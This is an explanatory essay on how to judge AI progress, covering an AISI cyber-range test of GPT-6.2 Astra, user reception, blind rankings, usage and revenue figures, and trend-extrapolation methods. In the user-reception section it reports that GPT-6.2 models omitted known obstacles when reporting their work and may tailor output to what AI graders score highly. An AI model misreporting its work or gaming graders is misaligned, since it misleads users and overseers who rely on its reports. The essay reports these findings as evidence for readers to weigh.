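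In the test described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on one machine with network access but no login details. Its goal was to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the company's research systems. It received no other guidance, and AISI had not planted a weakness for it to find. The models had to form hypotheses about the defences, run experiments and build their own tools, something AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

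Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security the typical time and cost:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection software, but no human or AI defenders were watching it. One of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was off, and the software patches dated from before September. A router configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models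 crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models' behaviour suggested abilities beyond those it had measured. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

This result doesn't show that the reviewers who criticized GPT-6.2 missed a leap, because GPT-6 Astra, which users had received well in September, also succeeded in every completed run. With both models at 100%, the test could distinguish them only by speed and cost. GPT-6.2 was about 2.8 times as fast and 2.6 times as cheap, and a 20% cut in its price per token accounts for only part of the saving.

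There is separate evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested both models on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, and GPT-6.2 Astra ran an attacker's code in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports these figures and says that OpenAI tightened the default restrictions because of this improvement. OpenAI acknowledged that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. A security professional could therefore have correctly found the product worse for this work even though the underlying model had become much better at it.

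The larger jump on the range was from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, to GPT-6 Astra. Even so, some subscribers were upset when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes one who called GPT-5.6 "the only model usable for cybersecurity research". The most likely explanation is that the newer models refused more of this person's requests, whereas AISI tested them with refusals turned off.

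The reviewers and AISI may not have tested exactly what the public received. AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that the company had changed the models substantially in the three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed those changes. AISI probably missed most of them too.

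### Where users are the better judges

Every's team is a better guide to choosing an office tool than results from AISI's range. The range was hard, but it had one exactly defined goal, and anyone could check whether the model had reached it. Most paid work lacks such a goal. Someone asked to improve a program, for example, has to guess what its owner cares about, leave alone what already works, and say honestly what went wrong.

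*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the finding in OpenAI's own safety documentation that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Such omissions can make a model less useful even if it succeeds just as often. In a hypothetical example, a job takes an hour by hand, the AI gets it right 60% of the time, and a person can check the result in ten minutes. The job then takes 34 minutes on average, counting the hour spent redoing each failure. If the model's reports leave out problems and a proper check takes 40 minutes, the average rises to 64 minutes, and the person would be better off without the AI.

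Small gains in reliability can also make a large difference on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes without an error in about 36% of attempts. At 99% per step, the figure is about 82%. An observer quoted by thezvi in 2025 suggested that most uses of AI were held back by rare cases and this kind of unreliability, so usefulness might jump even as gains in raw capability shrank. A product's usefulness can therefore stay flat through years of real gains in capability and then rise quickly.

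Test scores can also overstate what a model can do. thezvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. The model got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with a software set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, but scored 70.3% with the standard set-up, at about six times the cost. Obsolete argues that progress was continuing, but mentions two findings by METR that point the other way. In one experiment, AI tools appeared to slow programmers down. In another study, AI-written code that passed automatic tests still needed a lot of work before anyone could use it.

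These product problems also bear on capability, because working out what a person wants is itself a capability, and a model that misreads its instructions however much time it has is lacking it. But part of the trouble with GPT-6.2 lay in how people were using it. Several users who disliked talking to Astra had good results when another AI gave it narrow assignments and supervised it. The version in ChatGPT also got better at following instructions that users spelled out. OpenAI measured 78.1% success on especially difficult prompts, up from 62.5% for GPT-6, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT*. When the reviewer asked for five cheap dinners under several overlapping rules and changed one rule halfway through, the model kept to the rest. But Astra's critics mostly wanted good sense about things they had not spelled out.

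### Whether users can recognise a stronger model

Blind comparisons remove the effects of names, hype and loyalty. On the website LMArena, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Lambert reported in Interconnects at GPT-5's launch that the model ranked first in every category, while ChatGPT users were demanding its predecessor back. This suggests that much of the anger was about things a blind vote leaves out, such as usage limits, lost features and expectations. The rankings don't prove this, because LMArena's visitors are a different group from ChatGPT's subscribers, typically judge short exchanges and can be swayed by style. Lambert notes that companies can also game the rankings, though he thinks the rankings still correlate with real use.

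A crowd can detect differences between models that an individual cannot. LMArena's ratings use a formula borrowed from chess, which predicts that a model with a lead of *d* points should win a share of votes equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 30 points means winning about 54%. With a 30-point gap, a person who compared the two models on 20 questions would prefer the weaker one on about nine of them. It takes more than 500 votes to clearly distinguish a lead of that size from chance. A new model can therefore be better even if a single user feels that it isn't, and one user's feeling that it is slightly better is also weak evidence.

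People also overrate AI. The programmers in METR's experiment believed the tools were helping them when the tools were probably slowing them down. A journal editor commented on Newport's essay that AI-written submissions in the editor's own specialty were quickly recognisable as rubbish, while those on other subjects often looked good at a glance. If that experience is typical, people are worst at rating AI on the subjects where they most need its help. A reader of Obsolete raised the opposite difficulty, asking how people could tell whether a model already smarter than them had become twice as smart. Someone with a hard problem and a way to check the answer can still tell, which may be why mathematicians were among the few groups who liked GPT-6.2 from the start.

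### What a disappointing launch is evidence of

A disappointing launch is good evidence that the product helped people less than they had hoped, on the plan they had and with the work they gave it. That matters for forecasts of the next year or two, because a firm gains nothing from abilities its staff cannot use. A disappointing launch may also show what the company was aiming for. Altman wrote of GPT-5 that "the main thing we pushed for is real-world utility and mass accessibility/affordability".

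How much a user's disappointment with a product shows about AI capability depends on who the user is. Every's staff tried GPT-6.2 on their own work and compared it with other leading models, so their verdict is decent evidence that Astra's writing and judgement had not advanced. A free user's complaint that GPT-5 was curt in its first week is almost no evidence about its capability.

A bad launch is usually weak evidence that AI is nearing a ceiling. OpenAI designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, so its modest gain over o3 was a poor guide to what the company could do if it ignored cost. GPT-4.5 gave outsiders better evidence, because OpenAI had tried a much larger model and the extra size had improved it little. But that result only concerned the returns to one method at one time, and reinforcement learning was already producing gains. A plateau would be likely only if the strongest models from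 several developers stopped improving for a year or more, on tests where higher scores were still possible and on work hard enough to tell the models apart. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-6.2 came out in such a year.

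## Users, engagement and revenue as measures of progress

One user can easily misjudge a new model. AI companies' totals for users, time spent and revenue reduce this problem because they combine the decisions of hundreds of millions of people about whether to come back each week, and of businesses about whether to keep paying. But these totals also depend on things besides capability, such as how many people are left to sign up, how quickly a tool does its job and what a competitor charges.

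### User numbers

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines a weekly user as anyone who sent ChatGPT a message in the previous seven days. Someone who asks for a single recipe therefore counts the same as a programmer who uses it all week.

ChatGPT's weekly users rose from under 400 million in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). (An LLM is a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT.) Growth then slowed, and OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026). *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, collects the weekly user figures that OpenAI has announced. The last column of the table below gives the average monthly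 gain since the previous row.

| Date | Weekly users | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | – |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 11 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million | 33 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 50 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | 25 million |
| End of August 2026 | over 1 billion | 17 million |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million or more |

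ChatGPT gained about 200 million weekly users around the time of GPT-6's successful launch, after growing slowly in the first half of 2026. The monthly averages are rough, because OpenAI rounds its figures and chooses when to announce them. Part of the autumn jump probably happened earlier, since The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) appeared on 1 August. Still, anyone who concluded from the slow first half that ChatGPT was near its ceiling was wrong within months.

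### Why user growth levels off

Growth in users has to slow eventually, however good the product becomes, because each person counts only once. Suppose that a billion people could ever want a chatbot, and that each user would bring in one new user a year if everyone they talked to were a non-user. With 100 million users, nine in ten of the people they talk to are still available, so about 90 million join in a year. With 500 million users, half are available and 250 million join. With 900 million, one in ten is available and 90 million join. User numbers therefore follow a logistic curve, and the calculation doesn't depend on the chatbot's abilities.

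Some national markets already show signs of this saturation. By mid-2025, 30% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT every week. In polls cited by Epoch AI, the share of American adults using AI tools at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5% in early summer 2025 to 38.9% in November. In India, ChatGPT's daily users grew sevenfold in a year, and the country came to have more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States. OpenAI also reports the fastest relative growth in poorer countries. Because countries are at different stages of adoption, the worldwide user count can keep rising for years after growth levels off in the richest markets.

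The ceiling on the number of users can also rise. A cheaper plan, a version that works well in another language or a chatbot built into a messaging app brings in people who would never have signed up for the original product. Better models can also do this by making a chatbot useful to more people. A higher ceiling would be evidence of progress, but counting users doesn't show whether the ceiling has risen or an unchanged product is still spreading.

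The number of people using ChatGPT is also a poor guide to the number using AI. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from the analytics firm Apptopia. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, rose from 1.6% to 15.2%. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled over about the same period, but the market grew even faster. A forecaster who followed only ChatGPT would have mistaken some of its rivals' growth for a slowdown in AI use.

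Adding the companies' figures together doesn't solve this, because one in five AI users had more than one of the apps, according to Apptopia. The companies also count users over different periods. Google announced a billion Gemini users in August 2026, but that was a monthly count, as the Polish broadcaster TVN24 points out in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. Someone who opens an app on the first of each month is a monthly user all year but a weekly user for only about 12 weeks.

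### Engagement

Engagement figures can keep growing after the number of users has flattened. They also depend heavily on how they are measured. Visits to ChatGPT's website grew about 1.5-fold between November 2024 and November 2025, while weekly users grew about threefold. Epoch AI suggests that people were moving from the website to the phone app, which the web figures leave out. Website traffic was flat from September 2025, so someone looking only at that measure could have concluded that use had stopped growing. The average user of the ChatGPT app spent 17 minutes a day in it in November, about 6% more than in March. Gemini's users spent about 11 minutes, up roughly 120%.

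In January 2026, people who used Anthropic's Claude spent an average of 34.7 minutes a day on it, the longest of any app Apptopia compared, although Claude had fewer users than its main rivals. This may be because programmers and office workers spend longer on a task than people looking up a fact. If Claude had then attracted millions of casual users, its average would have fallen without anyone getting less out of it.

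OpenAI also measures depth of use. Six months after signing up, people were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task, out of 53 that OpenAI distinguishes. The increase in messages is better evidence, because the number of kinds of task tried is a running total that rises with each new one and never falls. Both results reflect both people learning to use the tool and OpenAI releasing better models during the months the study covered.

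A better tool may also take less of its user's time. An older model might need eight messages and 25 minutes of corrections to make a household budget spreadsheet, while a newer one needs one message and three minutes of checking. Messages and minutes both fall by almost 90%, though the user is better off. Likewise, an agent that works alone overnight on a programming job may receive a single message. Users might spend the time saved on more requests, which would raise engagement, but nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger. A chatbot can also lengthen sessions by flattering people or making them laugh.

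Most engagement depends little on the abilities that distinguish the best models. In Epoch AI's poll, about 58% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it to look up information, and only 18% for technical tasks. Abilities tend to improve together, so models that are better at programming have usually been better at answering questions too. But a year of great progress in mathematics and code could leave the typical user's habits unchanged.

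### What goes into a revenue figure

Revenue reflects how many people use a product, how intensely they use it and how much they are willing to pay. A company's revenue equals the total volume of AI that customers buy, multiplied by the company's share of that volume and by its average price. If total volume triples in a year, but the company's share falls from 50% to 40% and its price halves, its revenue grows by only 20%.

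Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how prices affect revenue. Revenue rose about 47%, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion, after growing 144% the quarter before. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that cheaper new models and discounts reduced potential revenue by about $600 million. Without those cuts, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown about 52%. But usage might have been lower at the old prices, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of price and usage.

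Even the slower growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue about 4.7 times in a year. Much of the growth came from existing customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. If the two figures cover the same sales, roughly three-quarters of Anthropic's revenue came from customers it already had a year earlier, and a count of customers would have missed most of the growth.

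Revenue leaves out most of the people who use AI. ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying customers in December 2026, about one in twelve of its weekly users. Many people also use free versions at work. In Epoch AI's poll, 36% of recent AI users had used it for their jobs, but only 18% said their employer provided a chatbot.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same scale

OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. That was roughly the same as at the end of September and nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter. The $50 billion is a yearly rate, while Anthropic's $17 billion is what it took in during a single quarter, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI is three times as big.

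The simplest correction is to compare quarters. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion. Anthropic's was $17 billion. These are annual rates of $40 billion and $68 billion, both lower than the companies' rates at the end of September because revenue was growing throughout the quarter. If Anthropic's revenue grew at a steady monthly pace, it was about $6.4 billion in September, an annual rate of about $77 billion.

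Annualised revenue can mislead in several ways. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled* notes that it is often based on a single month, so an unusually busy month counts 12 times over. OpenAI adds revenue from current subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. When a company is growing quickly, annualised revenue can be far above actual revenue for the year. Anthropic finished 2025 with annualised revenue of $9 billion but actual revenue of about $4.6 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*.

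Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share on certain partner sales, which would be $80 if the provider kept $20. Some investors had wanted a figure for OpenAI calculated with Anthropic's method, so news outlets reported in September that its annualised revenue was $70 billion. With OpenAI's own method, the figure was $50 billion.

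By Anthropic's method, it was at roughly $77 billion at the end of September and the other company was at roughly $70 billion, a lead of about a tenth. The estimate assumes steady growth within the quarter and relies on an adjustment that outsiders can't check, so which company led matters less than how much the gap changed with each correction.

OpenAI's flat autumn revenue is also hard to interpret. The people who spoke to the Journal mainly blamed GPT-6.2's poor reception, but the model came out too late to explain October's flat revenue. Its reception may explain the missed forecast if OpenAI had counted on a lift from the launch. Lower prices are another possible cause. In September OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which TVN24 describes as nearly as advanced as GPT-6.1 Astra and five times cheaper. A customer who moved work from a model at Astra's price to Sol would have to buy five times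 as much to spend the same amount, so people may have used much more of OpenAI's AI in those two months without paying more. Customers may also have gone to Anthropic or Google, which would be bad for OpenAI but wouldn't be much evidence about AI as a whole.

### The case for revenue

Despite these problems, revenue is probably the best of the three indicators of whether AI is useful. People who try a free chatbot out of curiosity add to the user count, but a business that pays a large bill every month has usually decided that the product is worth more than it costs. Revenue also covers every kind of work that customers will pay for, including work that no benchmark tests, and unlike a benchmark score it has no maximum. Businesses can be wrong about what helps them, especially when a technology is newly fashionable, but they can cancel when the next monthly bill arrives.

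*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) makes the strongest version of this argument. It estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled, from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Companies that already earn more than $1 billion a year very rarely double their revenue in a year. Combining the two companies' revenue removes the effect of customers switching between them. The paper points out that revenue also helps cause further progress, because it pays for computing power, which produces better models that bring in more revenue. The AI Futures Project has built a model that relates AI companies' revenue to the automation of programming and AI research.

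The argument from willingness to pay is weaker if a company raises its revenue by charging less than its product costs to provide. OpenAI lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Those losses include research and the training of future models, so they don't show that OpenAI sells its products below cost. Anthropic had more than 40% of its revenue left after paying for computing and other infrastructure, according to people familiar with its presentation to investors. That margin makes the argument stronger for Anthropic.

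But revenue is better evidence of AI's usefulness than of its current progress. You and Bye expect that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would keep growing for a while as more firms adopted existing ones. A forecaster who looked only at revenue might not notice the stall for a year or more. A price war could also hold revenue flat through a year of rapid improvement, which the forecaster might mistake for a stall.

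### Extending the revenue curve

The forecasts that rely most on revenue extrapolate its growth rate. Epoch AI puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, up from about $6.4 billion a year before. The earlier figure leaves out xAI, which was earning too little to change the result much. Revenue therefore grew by a factor of about 4.75 in one year.

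The world economy produces about $120 trillion of goods and services a year at current prices. If revenue kept growing 4.75-fold each year, it would reach $144 billion at the end of 2026, $686 billion in 2027, $3.3 trillion in 2028, $15 trillion in 2029 and $74 trillion in 2030. It would pass $120 trillion in the spring of 2031, a little over five years from the starting point. If the world economy grew by 5% a year in the meantime, this would happen about two months later. You and Bye assume slower growth, with revenue tripling each year from August 2026, and get about six years. They call this calculation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast.

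Revenue and output are different quantities, so the date is only a rough bound. Output counts only final goods, while revenue counts every sale along the way. If a software company buys $100 of Claude and uses it to write a program that it sells for $300, the two companies have $400 of revenue between them, but output includes only the $300. AI companies' revenue could therefore exceed world output. In practice, people also have to pay for food, housing and everything else, so revenue growth would almost certainly slow well before that point. The trend could continue only if AI made the world economy grow nearly fivefold every year.

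Revenue therefore can't keep growing as fast as it did in 2025, but the chart doesn't show when growth will slow. The table compares three paths that all begin with revenue rising from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. In the first, revenue keeps growing by 375% a year. In the other two, the growth rate falls each year, by a quarter in one and by half in the other.

| End of year | Constant growth rate | Rate falls by a quarter each year | Rate halves each year |
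|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $144 billion | $116 billion | $87 billion |
| 2027 | $686 billion | $360 billion | $169 billion |
| 2028 | $3.3 trillion | $931 billion | $249 billion |
| 2030 | $74 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $343 billion |

The first path would mean an economy unlike any in history by 2030, and the last would mean an industry smaller than today's largest technology companies. At the end of 2025, someone with only the revenue chart had no way to choose among the three paths. Revenue in 2026 has already ruled out the last one, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $87 billion by August. According to Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported*, sources expected Anthropic to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. If it does, and OpenAI stays at $50 billion, the total will be slightly above the first path. But a forecaster who started again from $150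 billion could draw the same three paths, and would still be unable to choose among them from revenue alone.

### The need for a causal account

The main objection to forecasting from revenue is that any growing business will eventually outgrow the world economy if someone extends its growth rate far enough. A bakery chain with $1 billion in sales that grows 10% a year would pass today's world output in about 123 years, and nobody takes this as evidence that bread will transform the economy. People know roughly how much bread anyone wants, so they dismiss the extrapolation. A forecaster who takes the AI version seriously must believe something about AI that isn't true of bread, and that belief needs evidence. A critic who doubts that AI will automate most work has no reason to change their mind just because the revenue extrapolation would require it.

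Defenders can fairly reply that the chart has some value even without a theory. Software companies' growth usually slows sharply once they have several billion dollars in revenue, so a forecaster who thought AI was an ordinary software business should have expected AI companies to slow down too. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found that no company had ever gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $65 billion in about seven months. This is strong evidence against the view that AI is an ordinary software business, although it doesn't by itself show which other view is right.

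You and Bye consider two explanations for the current burst of revenue growth. The first is that coding agents became good enough for everyday professional use in late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and revenue jumped as programmers adopted them. Similarly, after ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's revenue rose from $28 million in 2022 to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, then growth slowed to a tripling in 2024. If so, the current burst will also fade unless AI becomes good enough at another large category of work. The second explanation is that every improvement in capability opens a new market with its own adoption curve, so growth lasts as long as the models keep getting better. The two explanations lead to similar forecasts for 2026 but different ones for the period after most programmers have the tools.

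One way to test forecasts of continued revenue growth is to compare them with customers' budgets. Suppose a firm's AI spending equals 2% of its payroll and grows ninefold in a year, to 18%, as spending by Anthropic's existing customers did on average. Another ninefold increase would take it to 162%, which no firm could afford unless AI were replacing most of its staff or bringing in a great deal of new business. Spending by firms like this one therefore has to grow more slowly within a year or two, or large changes in employment or output should show up in their accounts. If AI companies' revenue keeps multiplying without such changes, the money must be coming from new customers and new kinds of work, and a forecaster would need to ask how many of those are left.

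## How a curve is fitted and how far it can be extended

Early growth in revenue, user numbers or the length of task an AI can complete is compatible with very different futures. The formulas of the two curves that forecasters usually fit show why.

### The exponential and the logistic curve

An exponential curve needs two numbers, a starting value *E*₀ and a doubling time *d*. Its value after time *t* is

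*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

With a doubling time of four months, the quantity grows eightfold in a year. A logistic curve needs a third number, the ceiling *L*:

*y*(*t*) = *E*(*t*) / (1 + *E*(*t*)/*L*)

Here *E*(*t*) is the exponential the quantity would follow without a ceiling. While *E* is tiny compared with *L*, the denominator is almost exactly 1 and the two curves nearly coincide. Once *E* is much larger than *L*, the fraction is close to *L*.

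The logistic curve falls short of the exponential by a fraction *E*/(*E* + *L*), where *E* is the exponential's current value and *L* is the ceiling. If the ceiling is ten times *E*, the shortfall is 1/11, or about 9%. For a quantity that doubles every four months, this is a delay of 17 days, and few measurements of AI are precise enough to detect it. At the inflection point, *E* equals *L* and the quantity is half of what the exponential would give.

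| Ceiling, compared with what the exponential would now give | Shortfall | Equivalent delay, with a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as high | 1% | 2 days |
| 10 times as high | 9% | 17 days |
| Twice as high | 33% | 10 weeks |
| The same (inflection point) | 50% | 4 months |

The height of the ceiling also has little effect on the date of the inflection point, which comes when the exponential reaches *L*. A ceiling 100 times higher delays it only by the time the exponential takes to grow 100-fold, which is 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months at four months each. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every measurement so far, disagree a hundredfold about the ceiling, and expect growth to start slowing only a little over two years apart.

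### Fitting a logistic curve too early

To fit a logistic curve, software tries many combinations of growth rate, ceiling and inflection date and keeps the one that passes closest to the data. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) showed that this works well once the data extend past the inflection point and badly before then. Early on, a wide range of combinations fit about equally well, and small random errors determine which one fits best. The best-fitting curve tends to put the inflection point close to the present. Because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, such a fit predicts that the quantity will level off at about twice its current level, whenever the forecaster fits the curve.

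Such forecasts have failed in important cases. A July 2020 paper fitted a logistic model to COVID-19 and predicted a worldwide total of about 14 million infections. The real number was already at least ten times as high when Sandberg and colleagues wrote. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world oil production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have since repeatedly predicted an imminent peak while production kept rising. Oil is finite, so these forecasters were right that a ceiling existed.

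Sandberg and colleagues also ran a test with artificial data. They took five noisy points from before the inflection point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and estimated the ceiling from those points. Over 500 repetitions the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. Both averages are close to the true ceiling, but any single estimate could be much further off. The procedure also assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, and nobody can put a comparable limit on the abilities of AI.

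Growth may also not follow a logistic curve. Sandberg and colleagues describe S-shaped curves that are exponential up to half the ceiling and then slow down. With such a curve, even an infinite number of exact early measurements would fit every sufficiently high ceiling. Early data can also fail to show the ceiling when a product spreads through groups that behave differently. If programmers adopt AI quickly and accountants turn out to have little use for it, a forecaster cannot use revenue from programmers to predict where total revenue will level off.

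Logistic curves are safer when something other than the data fixes the ceiling. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, and a chatbot can't have more users than there are people. Time horizons have no known maximum, and METR does not fit a logistic curve to them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that small differences in early data would give "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings). METR also reports no sign of a slowdown. This is evidence against a ceiling close to today's level, but a ceiling 100 times higher would not have caused a visible slowdown yet.

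In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists forecasters who said too soon that birth rates, solar power or, in the case of a Wharton team in 2026, METR's time horizons were levelling off. His examples are a good reason to distrust a plateau inferred from a rising curve, but they don't show that the exponential is right. A forecaster who extends the exponential for ten years is also making an assumption about the ceiling, that it is too high to matter by then.

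### How forecast error grows with distance

Even a trend that never bends becomes harder to predict the further ahead one looks. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly this happens for the costs of technologies ranging from transistors to beer. They modelled the logarithm of the cost as a *random walk with drift*:

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + *μ* + *n*

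The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock whose typical size is *K*. In this model, if a shortage raises the cost by 10% this year, every later cost will be 10% higher than it would otherwise have been. Someone who fits a straight line through all the data assumes instead that costs will soon return to the line.

To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and add the average past change for each year ahead. The forecast can go wrong because of shocks that haven't happened yet, and also because a short record gives a poor estimate of the average change, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. If the record contains *m* yearly changes and the forecast reaches *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is

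*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term comes from future shocks and the *τ*²/*m* term from error in estimating the trend. The table gives typical errors, expressed as factors, for *K* = 0.15, the value Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar panels. A factor of 2 means that the actual cost could easily be double or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Record of 5 yearly changes | Record of 33 yearly changes |
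|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

The longer record hardly improves a forecast one year ahead, but it halves the typical error twenty years ahead. This is because, when the trend is estimated from only five changes, the error in that estimate accounts for four-fifths of the squared error at twenty years.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by pretending to be in some past year, forecasting later costs from the six most recent years of data and comparing the forecasts with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Allowing for this would raise the ten-year figure for the short record from 2.3 to about 3. In the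 longer forecasts, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

The test somewhat favors extrapolation because Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs were not clearly falling over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster working at the time could not have known to leave them out. The data also cover the cost of making roughly the same thing, whereas the most important AI forecasts are about doing new things.

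With those cautions, the results give a rough idea of the uncertainty in an AI forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also fluctuate more, with *K* equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. On their logarithmic scale, a seven-month doubling time is a rate of 1.19 a year, so *K* would be about 0.92. The typical error in a five-year forecast from a seven-year record is then a factor of 15. The trend gives a 380-fold increase over those five years, with a typical range of about 25-fold to 5,700-fold. This range may be too wide, since no technology in the data improved this fast and joelbkr finds AI progress remarkably regular. But a factor of 15 is only a little over two years of progress at this pace, so forecasts of when AI will reach a given level are much less uncertain than forecasts of its level in a given year.

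### Moore's law and Wright's law

Farmer and Lafond's method treats progress as a function of time. It generalises *Moore's law*, the observation by Gordon Moore, a former head of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Theodore Wright proposed an alternative in 1936, after studying aircraft. According to *Wright's law*, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Progress then depends on how much has been produced, and time has no effect of its own.

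*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared these and four other proposed laws on 62 technologies, again by making forecasts from past data. Wright's law was the most accurate, but Moore's law came close. The economist Devendra Sahal had already given the likely reason, which is that production usually grows exponentially too. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls at a constant rate of 20% every three years, as in Moore's law. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' forecast errors were usually similar in direction and size.

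The two laws would give different forecasts if production grew more slowly, but Nagy and colleagues could not test this properly because annual production rarely fell much in their data. The same problem applies to AI. Capability has risen steadily since about 2019, and so has the money that companies put into it, so a chart of capability over time fits both the view that progress comes with time and the view that it comes with spending. The two views would predict different results only if spending slowed.

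Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula that combined both laws. It fit past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. An extra adjustable number always helps a curve fit past data, but the closer fit may only reflect noise. A logistic curve has one more adjustable number than an exponential, so a slightly closer fit by the logistic curve is weak evidence that a ceiling is near.

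### Lindy's law

When nobody understands what causes a trend, Alexander recommends defaulting to *Lindy's law*, the rule that a process will, on average, continue for about as long as it already has. He illustrates it with two geysers, an example the philosophers Monton and Kierland had also used. If one last erupted ten minutes ago and the other 100,000 years ago, a visitor who knows nothing else should expect the first to erupt much sooner. Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and gives it a 22% chance of ending within the next two years.

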